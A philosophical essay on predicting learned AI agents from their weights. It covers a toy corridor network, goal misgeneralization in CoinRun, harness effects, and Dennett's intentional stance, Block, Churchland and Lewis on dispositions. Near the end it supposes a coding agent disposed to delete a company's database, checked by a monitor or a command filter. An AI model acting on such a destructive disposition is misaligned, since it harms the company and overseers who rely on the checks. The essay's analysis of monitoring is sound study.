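# Can a learned AI agent's actions be predicted from its weights without modelling its goals?

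## What has to be predicted, and what the weights settle

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, in a way it acquired through training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs that play video games from the pixels on the screen, some robot controllers, and language-model systems that write software by issuing commands to a computer. Most are artificial neural networks, which are long calculations whose outcome depends on a list of numbers called weights (or parameters). Training adjusts the weights until the agent scores well by some measure, and after that they usually stay fixed.

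Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute the network's output for any input. Many philosophers and AI researchers nevertheless doubt that this is enough to predict usefully what the agent will do. They hold that useful prediction, especially in situations unlike past ones, requires treating the agent as having goals, beliefs or at least stable tendencies. It is hard to judge whether they are right without first knowing exactly what the predictor wants to predict and how much of it the weights determine.

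An agent works in rounds. In each round, it receives an observation, computes an action and carries it out. The action changes something in the agent's surroundings, and the next observation reflects that change. The policy is the function the agent uses to map observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The weights are the numbers that determine this function. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes when it turns a particular input into an output. Unlike the weights, they change with every observation. A rollout is a run of the agent through several rounds, in real or simulated surroundings.

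### The prediction problem

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the problem for agents that have learned from rewards and whose policy no longer changes. The predictor wants to estimate

P( F(future trajectory) | current state, current action ).

The trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from now to the end of the run. F picks out the feature of the trajectory to be predicted. The answer is a probability because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance.

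How hard the problem is depends on F. The easiest target is the next action on a given input, which we can get by running the policy on that input. A harder target is a sequence of actions, such as the next five moves of a game or the turns a self-driving car will make in the coming minute. The remaining target is an event, such as the car running a red light within the minute or before the journey ends. A forecast of an event can be right even if most of the individual actions in it are wrong, since many routes may lead through the same red light.

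The policy alone is not enough to predict events or sequences of actions. Chung and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the distribution of future actions directly from the policy, because its inputs would be future states, which are unknown.

### Two networks in a corridor

An example small enough to work by hand makes these points exact. An agent stands at position a in a corridor whose places run 0, 1, 2 and so on from left to right, and a piece of food lies at position f. The agent observes both numbers and steps one place to the right or to the left. Its network, A, has two hidden units (the units between input and output), with the activations

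h1 = ReLU(f − a) and h2 = ReLU(a − f),

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Network A scores "right" by h1 and "left" by h2, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. With a = 3 and f = 7, h1 is 4 and h2 is 0, so it goes right. With f = 1 the activations are 0 and 2, and it goes left.

Network B has the same shape but different weights. It gives "right" a score of 1 and "left" a score of 0 for every input, so it goes right in both cases.

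*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard form for networks with one hidden layer, and both networks fit it. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias), then applies a function such as ReLU to the sum. A further set of weights, the readout, combines the results into the network's outputs. Each network is described by ten numbers in this form.

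| Network | Into h1: from a, from f, bias | Into h2: from a, from f, bias | "Right": from h1, h2 | "Left": from h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A, hidden units swapped | 1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the food was always to the right of the agent in training. Then f − a was always positive, and both A and B went right at every step. Their logs would be identical, however many steps they covered. But their weights differ, and a little arithmetic on the weights shows that the agents will act differently when the food is on the left.

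A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training or recorded past and those it now faces. Such shifts are often unavoidable outside the laboratory. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists mechanical wear and human interference among the causes.

Something similar to the corridor case has happened in real training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. An observer of the training would have taken the agent for an A, but it was much closer to a B, though it missed the coin somewhat less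 often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have. There were also more than two candidates, since "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the training record equally well, and it took further experiments to favour the first.

The record here is limited by its range, not its length. One recorded step with food on the left would rule out B. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But widening the record helps only a predictor who already suspects which feature of the situation might matter.

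The same problem occurs outside games. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training procedures that can return many different models, all equally good on test cases from the training domain, which then behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The problem also occurs in small networks. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks, the size of A and B, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. From random starting weights they obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that solve the task by computing different functions.

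### Different weights, same policy

So the weights can distinguish agents that past behaviour cannot, but agents with different weights can still have the same policy. The middle row of the table is network A with its two hidden units in the opposite order. This change, called a hidden-unit permutation, alters eight of the ten numbers, but the agent responds to every input exactly as before. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that reordering the units within a layer leaves the function identical if the inverse reordering is applied to the weights of the next layer. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which give the same policy.

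If we make only half of the change, swapping the weights going into the hidden units but leaving the readout alone, the agent walks away from the food wherever the food is, even though only four numbers differ from the original. The distance between two lists of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently two agents will act.

Activations mislead in a similar way. Multiplying the weights into one of A's hidden units by ten and dividing its readout weights by ten makes the activation ten times larger but leaves the scores unchanged. Theiss and colleagues constructed wider networks that compute exactly the same function but differ almost completely in which inputs produce similar activations. Anyone predicting actions from weights or activations has to work out what the numbers do together, to avoid mistaking two ways of writing the same agent for two different agents.

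### The tenth action

Even someone who understands A perfectly cannot predict its tenth action from that understanding alone. If the agent again starts at 3 with the food at 7, A steps right four times and eats. If a new piece of food appears at that moment, the fifth action depends on its location, which the ten weights do not determine.

Suppose the predictor learns from some other source that new food appears at position 0 with probability p and at position 14 otherwise. Both are seven steps away, so A's tenth action is "left" with probability p. The full sequence is four steps right and then six left with probability p, and ten steps right otherwise. Some events are still certain. A will stand on position 5 within ten steps, since it crosses that position on its second step, but it will stand on position 2 in that time only with probability p.

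The extra source is a world model, a model of how the environment responds to actions. Either the agent or the person predicting it may have one. Chung and colleagues note that running the policy inside a perfect world model would give the exact distribution of future actions and events, but they set this case aside as impractical in most settings.

Predicting B requires no knowledge of its surroundings, because its weights alone show that every action will be "right". How much a predictor must know about the surroundings therefore depends on the policy. The more an agent's actions vary with its surroundings, the less anyone can predict from its weights alone, and this variation is largely what makes agents useful.

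### How far the weights fix the response

The weights fix the response to every input, with two qualifications. The ten numbers in the table determine nothing until we specify the network's design, which input is the agent's position, and which output moves it right. Also, in many agents the network outputs probabilities, from which the system draws an action at random, so the weights fix only the probability of each action.

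A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. An operator can stop it choosing tokens at random by always taking the most probable one (a "temperature" of 0), but the text can still vary from run to run. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model answered the same request a thousand times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

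The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and the order varied with how many other requests the server was handling. When the engineers held the order constant, all thousand texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds similar variation when the type or number of processors changes, and almost none at higher numerical precision. Operators can fix this engineering defect, though the system then runs somewhat more slowly. The defect matters for long rollouts because each token becomes part of the next input, so a rounding error can change everything that follows.

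A bigger reservation about agents built on language models is that their actions also depend on software outside the weights. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that a language model by itself is not yet an agent. It needs memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. The harness is the software that supplies these and calls the model in a loop. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them in the OpenHands harness and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI.

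Those figures rest on one scored run per task, so chance may account for some of the gap, though it is unlikely to account for 17 tasks. Li and colleagues also identify part of the cause. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs a final command hung and the model received no further observation. The model's weights were identical in every harness but its inputs differed, and someone predicting from the weights alone would have missed that difference.

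### Dispositions, goals and beliefs

A and B differed even before food first appeared on the left, though until then they had always acted the same way. Such a difference is usually called a difference in disposition, where a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody strikes it. On the simplest analysis, which philosophers dispute, a thing has this disposition if and only if it *would* shatter if struck. By that standard, A is disposed to go left when food is on the left, and B is not.

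A goal is an outcome that an agent's actions are organised to bring about across varied circumstances. A has a goal in a thin sense, because it heads for the food wherever the food is. It is harder to say whether B has the goal of reaching the right-hand end, because in an empty corridor an agent that seeks the end behaves the same as one that merely steps right. Only an agent that seeks the end would try to get round an obstacle. Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction between goal-directed "agents" and "devices" that simply carry out a policy. Their CoinRun player counts as an agent, because it got past enemies and obstacles on its way right.

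A belief is a state attributed to the agent that represents how things are and, together with the agent's goals, guides its actions. A has at most a rudimentary form of belief. Its input f is a sensor reading, so if the sensor reports 7 while the food is at 1, A walks right, away from the food. We can fairly explain this by saying that A takes the food to be at 7. Beliefs are closely related to dispositions. Mumford (1998) writes in *Dispositions* that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

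Two claims are easy to confuse. One is that the weights, together with the network's design and the harness, determine how the agent responds to each input. The other is that someone with limited time and information can predict the agent's actions without modelling its goals. Neither claim implies the other.

The same confusion arises in the philosophical debate over determinism. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that, for finite predictors, being determined and being predictable are "simply not logically connected at all". A chaotic system can follow fixed laws and still be unpredictable, while parts of a world without such laws might be easy to predict.

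In the corridor, both kinds of predictor succeed. One subtracts a from f at every step and never treats the food as the agent's goal. The other has never seen the weights. It assumes that the agent wants the food, which is roughly what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, and gets every response right with less work. With ten weights, the choice between them is a matter of taste. With billions of weights, and surroundings that nobody can model in full, calculating the response takes more than a few seconds, and the shortcut becomes more appealing. But the second predictor has to know that A is after the food and not the right-hand end, and nobody could have learned that from the training record.

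## The argument that prediction needs beliefs and goals

The predictor who assumes that the corridor agent wants its food is using a strategy that Dennett first described for a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how a human opponent could predict the computer's next move, and distinguishes three ways to do so, which he calls stances.

Using the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many relevant variables for anyone to try it. In practice, people use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't work.

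From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each will do its job. Someone who knows the program can work out its move by following its instructions. The parts may be whole strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors. By this definition, anyone who calculates a network's output from its weights is taking the design stance at a very fine grain, treating additions and multiplications as the parts and making no use of goals.

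An opponent who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine is well designed and in working order, and so will make the most rational move given its goals and information. "Intentional" is used here in the philosophical sense of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather, rather than being done on purpose. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 had become practically impossible to predict from any other stance. That was true for a person at the board, but a second copy of the computer would have given the same reply to the same moves (unless the program made random choices), and a learned agent is just as easy to copy.

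### How the intentional stance yields a prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict what an object will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that the object will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

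Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion, and that explanation itself involves mostly true beliefs. For desires, the rule is to start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add whatever the system believes is a means to its other ends.

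Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Following Dennett, we attribute to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid the cat. We then predict that it will go for the cheese, without needing to know anything about its brain or training.

Another of his mice has learned that it gets food if it walks four steps and pushes a bar with its nose. The experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away, which is a small distribution shift. A law linking the stimulus to the recorded bodily motions would predict that the mouse takes four steps and pushes its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food expects a fifth step. The example is a good argument for predicting from goals rather than from past movements alone. But someone who could calculate how the mouse's nervous system responds to a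 more distant bar would also predict the fifth step, so the example is not an argument against predicting from the mouse's internal workings.

Predictions of this kind can fail because the predictor misjudged the machine's information or goals, because more than one move is equally good given that information and those goals, or because the predictor is worse at chess than the machine. A design flaw can also cause a blunder that nobody who assumed the machine was rational could have foreseen. When a prediction about a person fails, we usually first revise the beliefs we attributed to him (perhaps he didn't hear) or how much we think his goals matter to him, and only then question his rationality. After too many revisions, we stop asking what would be reasonable for him to do and look for fixed patterns of response, which amounts to returning to the design stance.

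The intentional stance also gives only coarse predictions. Nobody can use it to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though one may be quite sure that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. It is therefore better suited to predicting events than exact sequences of actions.

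Dennett recommends the intentional stance where there is reason to think a system is well designed, and for animals he finds that reason in natural selection. For a learned agent, the reason has to come from training, which selects only for success in the situations that occur in it. Someone who asked what the CoinRun agent ought to want would have wrongly predicted that it would pursue the coin when the coin was moved from its usual place.

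### The Martians and the stockbroker

A predictor with enough computing power would seem not to need to attribute beliefs or goals to anyone. Dennett discusses this objection in *True Believers*, in a form he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Nozick's example, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. They know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. If beliefs are only an aid for less capable predictors, then whether we have any seems to depend on who is predicting our behaviour.

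Dennett accepts the Martians' predictions but argues that they can still miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Dennett says they miss the pattern if they do not see that countless other finger motions, or another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

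He then imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. From her side of the call, they learn that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and they hear her ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and let out two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing about the junction.

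Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because the Martian is already treating the human as a being with beliefs by competing with the human. He concludes that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and towards those they hope to learn from. Even if that is right, it hardly applies to someone who watches an agent from outside and does not want to learn from it.

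The reply to Nozick conflates three claims. The first is that treating the broker as someone who wants shares takes far less work than following his particles. The second is that we can tell from a description of his wants and beliefs which changes would have mattered. The third is that beliefs and desires exist whether or not anyone makes use of them. One can accept the first claim and reject the other two, as most people do when they say that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer.

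Dennett best illustrates the counterfactual claim in a footnote to *Real Patterns* about a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Someone who thinks in terms of beliefs knows at once that changing the meaning of the words affects the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters.

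A Martian could also find this out by recalculating the street with red letters, then with blue ones, then with different words. It could recalculate the stock market with other finger motions and group those that led to the same result. It would then have something like our notion of an order for 500 shares, without ever assuming that brokers are rational. Dennett could answer that the Martian has discovered the intentional pattern under another name. In *Intentional Systems* he says that it makes no difference to the calculation whether we call the attributed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". A predictor with unlimited computing power can work out any "what if" it thinks to ask, so for such a predictor the counterfactual claim becomes a claim about how much computation the prediction takes.

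### Compression and the reality of a pattern

Dennett uses six small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots, to explain what makes a pattern real. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, in amounts that varied between pictures, so the bars are nearly perfect in the cleanest picture and impossible to see in the noisiest.

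Sending an exact copy of a 900-dot black-and-white picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. We can send a clean picture with a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett uses the same idea to define a real pattern, which exists if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

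We can work out how much shorter the message gets. If each dot has a chance p of coming out in the wrong colour, an exact description needs on average about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

plus a little for describing the bars. With 1% noise that comes to about 73 bits. With 25%, the level in two of Dennett's pictures, it is about 730. With 50% it is the full 900, so no pattern remains. These figures assume an efficient code. Giving the number of each wrong dot takes ten bits, so at 25% noise a plain list of some 225 exceptions would be more than twice as long as the picture.

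An exact description of a noisy picture therefore saves little space. Leaving out the exceptions saves much more. The description "ten black, ten white" is only a few words long, and at 25% noise it is still right about three dots in four. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion.

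By this test, "it heads for the food" is a real pattern in network A's movements, because it replaces a log of any length. But not every attribution of a goal passes. In *True Believers*, Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the beliefs to fit. Saying that network B *wants* to go right likewise adds little to saying that it always goes right.

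Some philosophers find the test too loose. Millhouse (2021) complains that Dennett's commitment to realism remains unclear, and proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. A short program can interpret the system this way if it instantiates the pattern well. If the translation has to be long and contrived, that suggests the interpreter supplied the pattern.

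Dennett accepts in *Real Patterns* that there may be no deeper fact about which of two schemes for interpreting a person gives her real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. The schemes are about equally compact and, over the years, about equally successful, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak.

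This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about a rare but disastrous action, because a good average record doesn't show which scheme to trust in that case. Dennett allows that enough detail about Ella might have revealed the decision in advance, but says that examining it would have meant dropping to the design or physical stance.

### The chess player in the Game of Life

Jones and Brown can't see the source of the data they bet on, but in Dennett's other main example, the Game of Life, nothing is hidden. The game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it goes off. With this rule anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly, one tick at a time.

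Certain groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that regains its shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. To find out where a glider will be after 400 ticks, we can update a block of 25 cells 400 times, which takes 10,000 small calculations. We can also divide 400 by four to get the number of cells it will have moved, which is 100. This shortcut can fail if the glider runs into something on the way.

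One can build a general-purpose computer from gliders and other such objects. Dennett cites an estimate that a computer that also reproduces itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. An observer who has worked out which gliders stand for which moves can predict the next gliders to emerge by finding White's best move. Otherwise, the observer would have to compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

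The cell-by-cell calculation is always correct, so the example isolates the claim about how much computation prediction takes. Dennett accepts that when predictions conflict, the physical stance is more reliable than the design stance, which is more reliable than the intentional stance. The added reliability requires more computation, usually too much to be practical.

A network's weights are as open to inspection as the Life grid, but having them does not put someone in the Martians' position. The grid contains the chess player's whole world, including its opponent, whereas most of what determines an agent's next observation lies outside its weights.

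### Pegs, money and strict laws

Other philosophers have argued that a derivation from the lower level can be correct and still leave out what we wanted to know. In *Philosophy and our mental life*, Putnam describes a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high, and a cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch high. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. We could treat the peg and board as collections of atoms, calculate every possible path of the peg and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thinks this would be a terrible explanation, if it is one at all. The good explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg, at about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for the round hole. This explanation holds for wood, brass or anything else that keeps its shape.

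Putnam's subject is explanation. The atomic calculation is faultless as a prediction, but it has to be redone from the start if someone replaces the wooden peg with a brass one. The higher level doesn't always generalise better. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* points out that a fault in a program explains the errors of every computer that runs it, whatever the hardware, but that the program can't explain errors caused by vibration. Similarly, someone who thinks only about an agent's goals would struggle to foresee a command that hangs.

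In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extends the argument to all the sciences above physics, using the example of monetary exchange. People have paid with strings of wampum, banknotes and cheques, and a law of economics about monetary exchange applies to all of these payments. The payments have nothing interesting in common physically. We could replace "monetary exchange" with a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or", but the result would not look like a law of physics, and it would not cover the next kind of money that people invent. Fodor nevertheless holds that every exchange is a physical event.

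In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) distinguishes the claim that physics cannot explain some single occurrence that higher-level sciences can explain from the claim that it cannot explain some higher-level law. Sober criticises the attempt to refute reductionism on these grounds. Fodor's example gives little reason to accept the first claim, since each payment has its own physical history, however varied payments are in general.

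Most predictions about a learned agent concern single events, such as its next action. Fodor's point matters when someone wants a generalisation that also covers the agent's successors. "It heads for the food" remains true of network A after its hidden units change places, and it could remain true after retraining gives the network entirely new weights, even though a calculation from the old weights would then be useless.

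Putnam, quoted in a reply by Lugg, also argues that we can deduce that the peg and the board are rigid from their structure, but can't deduce that capitalist production relations exist from the structure of the brain, because that also depends on circumstances that are accidental from the lower-level point of view. Similarly, we can't tell from Network A's weights where the next food will appear. But we can't tell from its goal either, so we have to find out about the agent's surroundings separately whichever way we describe it.

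Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) argues that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. A strict law is one without exceptions or "other things being equal" clauses. His reason is that we can attribute a belief to someone only if it makes reasonable sense alongside their other beliefs, their desires and their actions. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this requirement, so nothing guarantees a fixed correspondence between mental and physical descriptions of a person.

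This still leaves room for physical prediction and for attempts to read beliefs from a brain or a network. Davidson also holds that each mental event that causes or results from a physical event *is* a physical event, and that strict laws cover it under its physical description, so the Martians could still make their predictions. Prediction also rarely needs strict laws. Geologists and doctors use generalisations that have exceptions, and a person who looks for beliefs in a network's activations could do the same.

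### A list of every sensible conversation

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a reason to doubt that a system has beliefs just because we can predict it well by attributing beliefs to it. It describes a machine whose programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the reply that comes next. For an hour its answers are as good as a person's. Block argues that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up replies, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends on how the system produces it.

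Nobody could build such a machine. Even if there were only two sensible choices for each word of a 300-word conversation, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block doesn't think this matters, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute that claim.

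Dennett observes that small additions to a designed system's abilities tend to multiply its internal complexity, and that the brain, being finite, compact and fast, must have some way to avoid this. No real agent with wide abilities can look up every case, so something inside it has to generalise, though the agent needn't contain anything resembling our beliefs. Dennett considers it beyond doubt that people's behaviour shows the pattern we describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He says it is a further hypothesis, which may be false, that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the one in behaviour.

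A judge could still take the intentional stance towards Block's machine, treating it as a sensible person, and predict it well for the whole hour. But the judge would learn nothing about the list that way, and would have to know how the machine works to foresee that its answers stop when the hour is up. The same applies to any agent that seems to pursue a goal as long as its situation resembles the ones in its training.

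### A theory that could be replaced

Paul Churchland takes a more radical view in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), arguing that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory and so could be false. One of its laws is that a person who wants something, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will perform that action unless something interferes. Churchland thinks we may conclude that beliefs don't exist, as scientists did with phlogiston and caloric fluid when they gave up the theories that described them. He argues that the everyday theory explains little about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, and fits poorly with what we are learning about the brain.

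Churchland accepts that folk psychology works. Dennett notes that Churchland had earlier called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement", unsurpassed as a guide to some of the most complex agents around us. But Churchland expects neuroscience to find something better. Dennett agrees that a lower-level theory is bound to predict some of what we now treat as noise, but doubts that people will switch to it if using it is nearly as laborious as following every neuron.

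That reply depends on how cumbersome the new theory would be, which nobody knows. It may also be weaker for artificial networks than for brains, because engineers can record every activation and have computers do the tedious part. But even if Churchland is right and a better vocabulary comes along, it will be useful only if it also leaves out most of the detail. His argument therefore challenges the claim that a predictor needs a description in terms of *beliefs and goals*, but not the more general claim that a predictor with limited resources needs some short description.

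### Needed in principle or only in practice

The Martians can predict what will happen physically without attributing beliefs or desires. They do need to attribute beliefs when the question is itself partly about beliefs, such as whether an agent will *lie* to its user. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, so even an unlimited predictor with a complete transcript of the agent's future output would have to attribute beliefs to pick out the lies. Predicting whether the agent will send a certain message or run a red light doesn't require this.

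In all other cases, the arguments support only the conclusion that limited predictors need a shortcut. Every predictor so far has been limited, but some more than others. Dennett had in mind an opponent who couldn't hope to calculate even the next move. Someone with an agent's weights and a suitable computer can quickly calculate its response to any one input, and needs a shortcut only when the inputs are unknown or too numerous to try. The shortcut also doesn't have to be a goal. The rule "it always goes right" is enough to predict everything network B does, and it attributes only a disposition to the network.

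## Whether dispositions are anything beyond the weights

A predictor attributes a disposition to network B if it includes anything about what B would do in situations that never arise. A crystal ball that showed only B's next ten steps would not attribute one. Ordinary predictors do, because they can be given a situation that the agent will never meet, and their answer amounts to a claim about what the agent *would* do there. For example, someone who works out from the weights how B responds to food at position 1 has made such a claim, even if food never appears there.

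In this weak sense, nobody can predict an agent's actions from its weights without modelling its dispositions. How large a concession this is depends on whether dispositions are anything beyond the structure that underlies them.

### Mental states as dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated beliefs, desires and many other mental states as dispositions to behave, not as hidden inner causes of behaviour. On this account, to believe that the shop shuts at five is to be disposed to set off in good time, to answer "five" if someone asks, and to turn back if you notice it is already ten past. A person who stays at home in silence all day, and so does none of these things, can still have the belief.

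Such a belief has many possible triggers, each with a different response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Ryle on these "multi-track" dispositions, gives electric charge as an example. The force on an electron depends on the size and distance of the other charge, yet one short formula, Coulomb's law, covers every case. Network A's tendency to head for the food likewise consists of a separate response to every pair of positions, and the sign of f − a gives all of them.

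### When the trigger changes the thing

Ryle also accepted the simple conditional analysis, on which a fragile glass is just one that would shatter if struck. C. B. Martin found counterexamples in which the trigger creates or removes the disposition. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, but it lacks the disposition to conduct while it is untouched, because it is dead. A reversed electro-fink makes a live wire go dead at a touch, so the wire has the disposition but would not conduct if touched.

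The reverse case has a fairly ordinary example. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same, if the effect we have in mind is enough current to electrocute someone. Suppose, similarly, that a coding agent is disposed to delete a company's database on request, but a monitor loads different weights as soon as such a request arrives. The database would survive the request despite the agent's disposition to delete it. An agent that keeps learning while in use could show the same pattern without a monitor, if the request itself changed its weights.

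Lewis repairs the analysis by asking what would happen if the thing stayed as it is for long enough to respond. Slightly simplified, his version is:

x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and x kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis requires B to be intrinsic because of cases such as a sorcerer who plans to cast a protective spell on a glass the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break, but it is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it must be as fragile as they are. The full version also requires B to be everything that x contributes to the response. Otherwise, a glass that had only half of what it needs to break, but would gain the other half when struck, would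 already count as fragile.

For a network, the weights are the obvious choice for B, and an engineer can carry out Lewis's test instead of imagining it. The engineer copies the weights to an isolated computer with no monitor, keeps them fixed and sends the request. The engineer should fix only the weights, because a network whose activations could not change could not respond to anything. Lewis rejects a simpler repair that would hold *all* of the glass's intrinsic character constant on similar grounds, since a glass that could not bend or vibrate could not break.

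Lewis's repair doesn't deal with every interference. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, even though it keeps its structure. Similarly, a filter that intercepts the agent's delete command prevents the deletion without changing the weights. Lewis suggests describing the trigger more exactly, as when we say that a poison kills if someone swallows it *without its antidote*. He suspects that the remaining disagreement is only about book-keeping. The difference matters for prediction, because someone who wants to know whether the database will survive has to take the filter into account, while someone deciding whether to remove the filter needs to predict what would happen without it.

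The requirement that B be intrinsic also affects whose disposition we are predicting. In another of Lewis's examples, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who troubles him will come to harm because he has a very big brother. Lewis says that the disposition to protect Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, if a language model can make payments only because its harness supplies a payment tool, the disposition to pay belongs to the model and harness together, so it is not entirely in the weights.

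### The same thing, or something it gives rise to

Lewis calls B the *causal basis* of the disposition. Many philosophers call it the categorical basis, but Lewis avoids that term because it implies that the basis is not itself a disposition. The same caution applies to networks, because a weight can be described as a disposition of a very small part of the network. The weight of −1 from a into A's first hidden unit means that the unit's sum would fall by one if a rose by one. The weights are in turn stored as electric charges in memory chips, and many philosophers think charge is dispositional too. A predictor doesn't need to settle where this series of dispositions ends. The weights can serve as the basis as long as the network's design and the machinery that runs it stay the same, much as Lewis says that exact duplicates share their dispositions only under the same laws of nature.

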